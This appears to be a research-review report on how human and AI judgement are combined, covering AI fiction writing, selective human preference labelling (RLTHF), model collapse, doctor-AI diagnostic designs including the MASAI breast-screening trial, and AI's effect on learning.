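The best evidence that models can match trained writers comes from training on books rather than edits. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 trained writers and three AI models to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The writers then judged the excerpts blind in pairs. Three writers judged each pair, and none judged their own work.

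When the models had only a prompt with instructions and sample passages, the experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs. The researchers then trained GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and the experts preferred the AI excerpt in 62% of pairs.

This big reversal cost little. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, report a median cost of $81 per author for what appears to be the same experiment with more general readers. An AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from the specially trained models.

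The task suited the models, though. The prompt described each excerpt's content in detail, so nobody had to invent a story, and the human writers were imitating someone else's voice. The excerpts were also far too short to test plotting. And the training improved the first draft, so this wasn't refinement.

Even before the special training, a panel of general readers preferred the AI excerpt in 56% of pairs. They tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow, while the experts looked at narrative voice, imagery and whether a passage explained too much. A professional's edit may therefore not improve the text for some readers, and may even make it worse for them. Before paying for editing, it makes sense to test it on the intended audience.

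All of those models date from 2024. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool developed with writers, notes that newer models' creative writing seems to be improving. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) says long fiction remains hard, and its early results on complete AI-written novels vary a lot with the prompts and workflow.

Newer models still have recognisable writing habits. In *Frontier models need only one text* (late November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly identified which of three companies' models had written a text in 98% of cases. The trained writers in the book experiment tended to dislike the prompted excerpts that a detector rated most obviously artificial, though recognisable prose isn't necessarily bad. None of these studies repeats the LAMP test with a model from late 2026, so the size of the current gap is unknown.

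### Teaching a model to edit as people do

In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) worked on rude or unclear arguments from online discussions rather than literary prose. They had noticed that models scatter small, interdependent changes across a text and often alter its meaning. Human editors, by contrast, tend to make self-contained changes that an author can accept or reject one at a time.

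The reward used to train Llama 3.1 8B combined the appropriateness of the finished argument with the share of edits that passed three checks: the sentence kept its meaning, it stayed fluent, and the pattern of deletions and additions resembled that of human editors.

After training, 67% of the model's edits passed all three checks, compared with 54% before and 62% for GPT-5. Human raters' average score for how human-like the edits were rose only from 4.42 to 4.46 out of 5.

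Repeating the process had a larger effect. Three raters compared several versions of 100 arguments and ranked the eleventh-round version first in 82% of comparisons, against 9% for the first-round version. But by the eleventh round, the share of edits that passed the fluency check had fallen by 30 percentage points, and the arguments had drifted from what their authors wrote. The raters judged overall quality, and nobody asked the authors whether the polite version still made their point.

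Ziegenbein and colleagues recommend that an author review every suggested edit before accepting it. Because each edit is meant to stand alone, the author could accept one that removes an insult and reject another that weakens the conclusion.

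## Preference labels: sending people only the cases the model gets wrong

Clicking on the better of two answers is much quicker than editing one, but developers usually need tens of thousands of these preference labels. RLTHF, a method that Microsoft and UCLA researchers published in February 2025, tries to avoid most of that work by having a model label every pair of answers and people relabel only the pairs it has probably got wrong. In the published tests, human labels for 6–7% of the pairs worked at least as well as human labels for all of them. The idea is good, but the tests used a stand-in for human judgement instead of live annotators, and the stand-in was much easier to predict than people are.

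### From human labels to AI labels

Developers have tried to use fewer human labels from the beginning. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained systems on people's comparisons and aimed to ask for as few as possible. The software picked the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most for people to compare. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), people had to judge as little as 1% of a system's actions.

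In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) then replaced the people who labeled harmlessness with a model that compared answers using about ten written principles. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues argued that a short list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, but warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions get made.

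Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI and human preference labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) and had people judge the results. Evaluators preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-trained model. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. The AI-trained model also gave harmless replies more often (88% against 76%), and its labels cost less than a tenth as much. Mixing both kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone, although Lee and colleagues thought a different mixture might.

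*RLTHF* is one such mixture. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argue that a general-purpose model may roughly predict what people like but not what a particular customer wants, so the pairs it gets wrong are often the ones that matter most for customising a model.

### How the method finds suspect labels

RLTHF looks for suspect labels with a reward model. For a prompt *x*, the reward gap is

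gap = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

where *r* is the reward model's score, y₁ is the answer that the label marks as better, and y₂ is the other answer. A large positive gap means that the reward model strongly agrees with the label. The gap can be negative even though the reward model trained on that very label, because it mainly learns the patterns that most labels share.

The cycle runs as follows:

1. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair according to written instructions.
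2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. The software ranks the pairs by reward gap and finds two points where the ranked gaps change sharply. Labels above the upper point are usually right, and labels below the lower point are often wrong.
4. The software swaps the labels at the very bottom automatically. People relabel pairs starting just above those.
5. The human labels go into the next training set four times each, to give them more weight, together with the trusted AI labels. Many doubtful AI labels stay out.
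6. A new reward model trains on this set, and the ranking starts again.

Suppose a software company wants customer-service replies that answer the question. A model has labelled six pairs of replies. The upper point is at a gap of 2, so the software swaps any label with a gap below −2.

| Pair | Score of the answer labelled better | Score of the other answer | Gap | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
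| A | 3.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 | Keep the label |
| B | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 | Keep the label |
| C | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Leave out for now |
| D | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | Ask a person |
| E | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.9 | Ask a person |
| F | 0.1 | 2.6 | −2.5 | Swap the label |

In pair E, the labelling model chose a friendly reply that never answers the question. Most of its other labels favour replies that answer the question, so the reward model gives this label only a 29% chance of being right. A person reverses the label on E and confirms the one on D. Each pair then appears four times in the next training set, which should also improve the scores of similar replies that nobody has checked.

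Xu and colleagues ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. In early rounds they left out a wide band of doubtful labels and narrowed the band as the labels became more accurate.

### What the human labels added

The tests used two public datasets, HH-RLHF (161,000 training pairs of replies to conversations) and TL;DR (93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts). On HH-RLHF, label accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% when people labeled 6% of the pairs, or about 9,700. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when they labeled 7%, or about 6,500. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy on new pairs, so the reward model must have generalized from the corrections.

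Labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs worked far worse. On HH-RLHF, the targeted labels raised accuracy 15.9 times as much per label, which implies that the random labels added only about one percentage point.

But that comparison changes more than the choice of pairs, because the random version also lacked the repetition of human labels and the removal of doubtful AI ones. An experiment that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini suggests that both matter a lot:

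| Version | HH-RLHF accuracy after five rounds | TL;DR accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, without repetition or removal | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The first reward model had scored 75.0% and 74.7%, so targeted human labels achieved almost nothing without the other two steps. Xu and colleagues didn't test random human labels with those steps, which leaves it unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing which cases to send to people.

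Spreading the human labels over four rounds also raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once. Smaller batches brought no clear benefit, and Xu and colleagues recommend just two.

They then trained a small language model on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether its answers were better than those of a starting model that had only learned to imitate good examples.

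| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF beat the cleaned human labels by 2.4 and 2.1 points. With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, chance could shift such a difference by roughly two points either way, and a second training run might shift it further. It is therefore safer to conclude that RLTHF is as good as full human labelling than that it is better.

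The last row also supports Lee and colleagues. On these two datasets, the original human labels did hardly any better than GPT-4o's, so replacing all the AI labels with ordinary human ones would have wasted money.

### The people were a reward model

The "human" answers in these experiments came from existing labels. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then swapped the labels on pairs where the model scored the answer people had rejected higher. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

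The original labels contain many mistakes, and the table shows that swapping labels helped. But if Xu and colleagues swapped every label that differed from the reward model's prediction, as they describe, then all the resulting labels match its predictions. The experiment therefore mostly tests how quickly a new reward model can learn to imitate the first.

People are much less consistent. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between annotators on HH-RLHF. If annotators are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, each must be right about 75% of the time. Even a perfect predictor would then match only about 75% of the original labels, so an accuracy of 89.6% is weak evidence of how the method would perform with real annotators.

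The 6% figure has a related problem. The "human" answers came from a reward model trained on the full set of human labels, so each answer drew on the judgments of many more people than the one it stood for. A company that starts with no human labels can't get answers like that.

Real annotators would also find the selected pairs unusually hard. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 160 people an interface that breaks each answer into separate claims. The interface raised accuracy by about 5%, and by more when people were unsure, but each judgement took 18 seconds longer. Labelling 6% of the pairs may well take more than 6% of the time.

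Reusing old labels is common in this field, partly because good new ones are scarce. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tests ways to choose pairs for labelling, but uses a large model instead of people to label them.

The RLTHF paper also leaves out an obvious comparison with training on the 9,700 human labels alone. Galatolo and Beloucif used 500 human labels to train a very simple classifier on a model's internal activity, then used it to label up to 50,000 pairs. For four of five models, this beat training directly on the 500 labels, but direct training caught up somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. Their training method is sensitive to wrong labels, and a model judged most of the results, so the crossover could be higher in other setups. Still,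 RLTHF used several times that many human labels, and without the missing comparison, nobody knows how much its AI labels added.

### Mistakes that don't stand out

RLTHF can find a wrong label only if it departs from the labelling model's usual pattern. Suppose the company wants short replies, but the model always prefers long ones. The reward model learns the same preference, so it gives those pairs large positive gaps and RLTHF accepts their wrong labels. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes the errors in AI labels as systematic rather than random, and RLTHF tends to miss systematic errors.

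As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have users check a sample of the trusted labels before the first round. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which on HH-RLHF is at most about 160 pairs. That is enough to notice if the model always prefers long replies. But if a systematic mistake affects 1% of the trusted labels, a sample of 160 will contain no examples of it one time in five.

A better way to find such mistakes is to compare the reward model with careful human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) did this at a much larger scale. People labelled a reference set, and software searched for new pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong. Other models labelled these pairs, with relevant human labels in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, an automatic stage expanded the collection to 26 million. A shared mistake can still go undetected,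 but only if the reference set has no pairs that expose it.

Liu and colleagues also found that, in a single round, filtering new pairs with AI labels alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, and annotators with guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI tools added 3.2. These experiments are small, but they suggest that careful labels are worth paying for if people will see only a few of the pairs.

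Automatically swapping suspect labels can make the trained model worse. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways to clean preference data and found that removing suspect pairs generally worked better than swapping their labels. On HH-RLHF, swapping by reward gap lowered the model's average score from 6.00 to 5.25, while removing pairs raised it to 6.33. Using a majority vote of six reward models to choose which pairs to remove raised it to 7.29. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that swapping helped on the same dataset, though the two teams used different models and measures.

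Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from another dataset and found that many had bad prompts, such as a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither answer to these prompts was good, so swapping the label couldn't help. People who relabel pairs should therefore be able to discard a pair.

Some pairs also need labels from more than one person. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) presents a method that corrects suspect labels without people, and proves that having only one label per pair limits what any such method can recover. If the two answers are close in quality, a single label isn't enough to tell a mistake from a genuine preference.

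### When labelling everything by model is enough

For some tasks, it may be best to add no human labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared ways of labelling TikTok comments for hate speech, which is a simpler job than comparing two answers. A classifier trained on 25,000 AI labels, which cost $29, scored 0.771 out of 1, while one trained on the full set of human labels, which cost $316, scored 0.726. Choosing which comments people labelled gave a score of 0.703, compared with 0.677 for a random choice, but this was still below the score with AI labels. Human labels gave better results than AI labels for one of the four classifiers tested.

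The labelling model doesn't have to be large, either. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a tiny model on some of the human labels in HH-RLHF and had it label the rest. Models trained on its labels matched or beat models trained on the human labels for the same pairs. Where the tiny model disagreed with people, nearly half of its choices were better. This approach still needs some human labels at the start, but nobody has to check the doubtful cases. For image generators, *DeDPO* (2026) reports that AI labels, after a statistical correction for bias, matched or beat full human labelling.

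*ABC-Align* cites a proof that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, correcting the judge's bias can at most halve the number of true labels needed. This limit was less of a problem for RLTHF, because GPT-4o is far stronger than the small model that trained on its labels. A developer working on the strongest available model has no stronger model to label the data.

### Training on a model's own outputs

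The RLTHF run without human labels is a mild case of a model learning from itself, because only the labels changed from round to round. Its accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 75.7% over five rounds on HH-RLHF. Quality can decay much more when each new model trains on text that the previous one wrote.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and the next model trains on 1,000 sentences from the current one. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model never learns the phrase and can't pass it on. Small errors also build up, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes as part of the language.

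The simplest remedy is to keep the human text. In the language experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, keeping 10% of the original data in every generation greatly reduced the damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models avoided collapse when each generation's output was added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. Developers can usually do this, so they have little reason to create the conditions that produced the worst results.

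Filtering can also prevent collapse, even with an imperfect checker, as *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found in tests on matrix calculations and news summaries. Recognising a good output is usually easier than writing one, which may also be why Lee and colleagues were able to improve a model using its own scores as the reward. People preferred the improved model's replies to the starting model's 66% of the time, but this was after one generation of training rather than ten.

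Liu and colleagues don't cover repeated generations either, but their results show how much the filter matters. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve their starting reward model, while adding filtered pairs kept improving it. In their single-round test, nearly all of the benefit came from people.

A filter is most useful when it can catch mistakes that the model can't, as running a program or checking a proof does. A model judge that favours AI-written prose may approve the habits that need removing. No filter can restore a phrase that no longer appears in any output, so developers who train repeatedly on AI text should keep the original human data. They should also have people read some of what the filter approved, not just what it rejected.

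## Medical judgements: three ways to combine a doctor and a model

The tests of RLTHF used a reward model in place of people. Medical researchers have tried similar arrangements with real doctors, including in one trial with more than 100,000 patients. Diagnoses are also easier to mark than essays because most turn out to be right or wrong, although that can take years.

A hospital can show a doctor the model's answer and let the doctor make the final decision. It can use a risk score from the model to decide how many doctors look at a case. Or it can have doctors and models judge separately and use software to pool their answers. The risk-score design has by far the best evidence. But its trial used a model that worked well throughout, while the main study of doctors making the final decision used a model that researchers had designed to fail, so the results don't prove that one design is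 better than another.

### The doctor has the last word

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The instructions described the system as 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten recordings, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

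The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for human oversight: the doctor and the model together should beat the model alone, or they should at least do no worse than the doctor alone. On the first ten recordings, the participants missed the first standard, since the model alone scored 90%. On the other 30 they beat the failing model but did worse than participants judging without it. (A later section looks at how people and AI do together on average across many experiments.)

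A doctor who doesn't know the right answer can see when the model disagrees with them but not when it is wrong, which makes a failing model hard to notice. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time without help and makes mistakes independently of the model. At the accuracy levels in this experiment, the two would disagree on about 2.6 of the first ten recordings, 4.4 of the next ten, 5 of the third ten and 8 of the last. A rise from three disagreements to four or five could easily come from a run of hard cases, but eight out of ten is much harder to explain that way. A participant who realised that the model was always wrong on the last ten recordings could have reversed every recommendation and scored 100% on them.

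### Why forming a view first did not help

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. This second procedure is a cognitive forcing technique, meant to make people think for themselves before the advice can influence them.

Judging first showed no sign of a benefit. On the last ten recordings, the people who had judged first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. Based on the published averages and spreads, chance would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time with groups of 24, so the result doesn't establish that judging first does harm.

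These participants' first judgements stayed about as accurate to the end, so they often had the right answer and gave it up. In terms of the earlier formula, seeing the recommendation is a round of refinement applied to the doctor's own answer. When the question has only two answers and the model is always wrong, the model agrees with the doctor's mistakes and contradicts only the right answers, so this round can introduce errors but can't help correct them.

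Participants also lost confidence in their first judgements before they lost trust in the system, although their accuracy didn't fall. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the model.

The researchers also list several limits. The decline was fast, always came in the same order and ended at zero, while a real fault might be subtle or come and go. Participants had no patient in front of them and little other information. The mismatched pictures appeared with the worst advice, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The bad advice seems the more likely cause, though, since the first judgements used the same mismatched pictures and didn't get worse.

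Judging first may still be useful to the hospital, because it records what doctors thought before the model influenced them. In the example above, the rate of disagreement rises from 26% to 44% when the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. One doctor couldn't detect that rise in ten cases, but a hospital that logs 1,000 cases would almost certainly notice it. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers should monitor the system, because they are better placed to spot a fault than a doctor under time pressure.

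### Too much trust and too little

Experience gives some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% with correct suggestions to 20% with wrong ones, while very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but only 11 of their participants were experienced physicians.

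Advice from a good model helps on balance. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, simulated advice that was right 86% of the time improved diagnostic accuracy, although medical students were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong.

Doctors' reluctance to follow a model protects them when it is wrong, but it can also lead them to ignore good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of cases of a severely narrowed heart valve, while the AI system identified every case. Yet the cardiologists' reports changed little after they saw its output, especially those of the most experienced, though they reported faster and agreed with one another more.

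Schlicker and colleagues propose that AI systems show explanations or signs of uncertainty, but explanations need testing before anyone relies on them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which a model gave fluent explanations of its skin diagnoses. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians didn't show this pattern, so the risk may be greater for patients using such tools at home. But Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, report that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions.

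### A risk score decides how many radiologists look

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether most women need only one. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, set out the rule:

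- one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9;
- two radiologists read those that scored 10;
- the software flagged the riskiest 1% or so, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw only after looking at the images without them.

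The rule makes sense because the score puts most of the cancers in a small group. In earlier studies of the same software, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening were in examinations that scored 10. If that held in MASAI, where 3,800 examinations scored 10, screening found cancer in about one in 13 of those women and one in 1,200 of the others. The rule works like selective labelling, but it uses a score that researchers had already checked against real outcomes.

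*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detection and workload figures. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, after a normal result.

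| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

So radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

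The interval cancers were the trial's main measure because they tend to be more aggressive. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The count was lower, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an upper limit below 20% more, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed. The results support the conclusion that halving the reading didn't make screening much less safe, but they don't show that it prevented interval cancers.

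Counting both screening and interval cancers, the AI group had 420 and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same amount of disease, so most of the extra 65 were probably cancers that would have surfaced later or never. Early detection could save lives if the cancers would have surfaced later, but treating those that never would have only does harm. It is encouraging that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones, and that there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive type that adds most to overtreatment. Results from later screening rounds would help show how many of the extra cancers would have surfaced eventually.

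### What the trial did not test

Removing a second reader can't increase detection, so the increase must come from the scores and marks that the remaining radiologists saw. In the earlier studies, 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening, which suggests that the software was picking up signs that radiologists had passed over. MASAI tested the routing, scores and marks together, but it seems likely that the routing saved time and that the marks helped radiologists find more cancers.

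The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the software had flagged as extra-high risk, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Like the contractors who deleted CriticGPT's false alarms, they spent much of their effort rejecting the model's suggestions. Hernström and colleagues credit this with keeping false alarms low.

The radiologists may also have learned to use the AI better during the trial. Cancer detection was 20% higher with AI in the first 80,000 women but 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists grew used to the software and saw from the follow-up of recalled women when it had been right. The rise from 20% to 29% could also be due to chance.

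MASAI doesn't show how well this arrangement would work if the model gave wrong scores without any sign of failure. In 342 cases the software crashed or returned no score, and those women got two readers as usual. But if it began giving low scores to women with cancer, they would have only one reader, who would see a reassuring score. The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores to make them less suspicious of low-risk images, so this design also relies on trust.

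Spot checks would barely help, because having two radiologists read a random 2% of the low-scoring examinations would add nearly 1,000 readings and find about one cancer. Waiting for interval cancers to appear takes up to two years. A more practical safeguard would be to run the software regularly on old mammograms with known outcomes, and to watch for sudden changes in how many women get each score.

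The trial used one brand of AI software, one make of mammography machine and mostly very experienced radiologists in one part of Sweden. Even so, Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method. England is starting a much larger trial, a three-year programme for nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

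A Spanish trial went further and had no one read the low-risk mammograms. According to the Institut national du cancer, the French cancer agency, the trial applied both this method and ordinary double reading to the same 31,301 women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read about a third of the examinations and detection rose by 15%, but recalls also rose by nearly 15%. In MASAI, recalls rose by 8%, which was not statistically significant. The two trials differ in too many ways to attribute the Spanish trial's extra recalls to removing the last reader, but a health service would have to weigh the extra recalls against the time saved.

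### Doctors and models judge separately

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, used 2,133 written case descriptions from an online training platform and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had already submitted there. Each diagnosis was a single disease or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. Software matched different names for the same disease and then combined the lists. The doctors and the models had no access to each other's answers.

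The combination rule gives a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. Suppose a patient has a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and two doctors and a model each put it second, behind three different mistakes:

| Diagnosis | Doctor A | Doctor B | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
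| Pneumonia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heart attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inflamed heart lining | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pooled answer is right although nobody's first choice was. The mistakes scatter, while the correct diagnosis collects points from everyone. If the model had shared Doctor A's mistake and put pneumonia first, pneumonia would have scored 2 and won. (The study also gave more weight to more accurate sources, which this example leaves out.)

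Doctors and models make different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34–54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual doctor listed it 30–38% of the time and often put it first. Two models agreed with each other more than a model agreed with a doctor, especially when both were wrong, so a second model adds less new information than a doctor.

As a result, one doctor plus one model did better than either alone, and mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models. Adding a doctor improved even the combined answer of all five models, which alone beat 85% of the doctors. Adding a good model to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

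Pooling suits open questions like these because mistakes can be spread across thousands of possible wrong answers. The heart-sounds task has only two possible answers, so everyone who is wrong about a case gives the same wrong answer. One doctor and one equally weighted model would tie whenever they disagreed.

The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over everyday ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* also points out that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee the best treatment.

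The result may no longer hold, since all five models date from 2024 or earlier. Medical Economics reports that o3, a later OpenAI model, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians on 302 of them. In the Max Planck study, physicians added least to the best model. A doctor might therefore add very little to a model from late 2026, and giving the two equal weight could make the answer worse. But a doctor who is no better than the model can still help if the doctor is right in some of the cases the model gets wrong and there is a rule for identifying those cases.

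### What each design asks of the doctor

Reviewing the model's recommendation and making the final decision is the hardest of the three roles for a doctor, who has to notice when a usually reliable system is wrong without knowing the right answer. It also saves little time, because checking a recommendation properly means making the diagnosis anyway.

When cases are routed by risk score, doctors have two different jobs. High-scoring cases need careful judgement and a willingness to reject the software's marks. Low-scoring cases need close attention even though they rarely contain cancer. Routing removes second readings, but it doesn't make reading the low-scoring cases less monotonous. At the rate estimated above, a radiologist who read 5,000 of them a year would find about four cancers.

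Pooling is the easiest of the three to do well because doctors just do their ordinary job. But each doctor has to diagnose the case in full before looking at the model's answer. A busy doctor who glances at the model's answer first will start to share its mistakes, and the pooled answer will lose much of its advantage without anyone noticing. Zöller and colleagues suggest saving time by asking a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the models or isn't confident. That would combine pooling with routing, though they didn't test it in this study.

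Independent diagnoses should also make better training data than approved ones, because when a doctor changes a label to match the model's mistake, training on that label reinforces the mistake. None of these studies trained a model on its results. However, the training data for the MASAI software included old mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had overlooked.

### How diagnosis compares with text and code

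Some of this also applies to essays and programs, where a reviewer who sees a confident draft first may stop looking for faults. As with the interview answers, pooling judgements would not reveal a symptom that nobody asked the patient about.

A diagnosis can't be refined a little at a time the way an essay can. A model can improve an essay's weakest paragraph and leave the rest alone, but a patient either has the disease or doesn't. Further thought without new information may only switch the answer back and forth, so the useful next step is often another scan or a biopsy.

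A hospital also can't run 500 attempts and keep the best, as AlphaEvolve does, because it has no quick test for which answer is right. A single accuracy figure would also be dangerous, because a screening programme that told every woman she was healthy would have been right for more than 99% of the women in MASAI and found no cancers. People have to count missed cancers and false alarms separately and decide how many of one they would accept to avoid the other.

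## Programming and school mathematics: what people learn when AI does the refining

Radiologists can overrule a model only because they spent years learning to read mammograms. People usually acquire that skill by doing the work, getting some of it wrong and finding out why. If a model does the correcting, the output may improve while the person learns less. Two randomised trials, one with programmers and one with high-school students, found this. In other experiments, people learned more with AI than without it, so the harm isn't inevitable.

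### Three things that people call learning

Suppose a programmer spends an hour working with an unfamiliar tool with a model's help. The programmer may feel more capable (confidence), the program may work better than it would have without the model (assisted performance), or the programmer may be able to write and repair a similar program alone the following week (retained skill).

People can become more confident without learning more. The interview candidates became more confident, but nobody reported whether they had become better at interviews. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, includes clearer examples. In an English experiment, 344 pupils studied two texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. They preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more, but those who used it alone learned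 the least.

In another experiment in the review, teaching assistants on an American economics course gave nearly twice as much feedback when a model suggested comments. Their students' revised essays scored higher, but the students did not score significantly higher on a later test.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a trial they ran at Anthropic with 52 programmers. All used Python every week, but none had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Both groups could search the web.

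The programmers had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and to write code that retrieves records and handles any that are missing. Then, without AI, they took a quiz on Trio's concepts, reading code, and finding errors.

Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Shen and Tamkin report a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Chance would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.01), but its true size is very uncertain because the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

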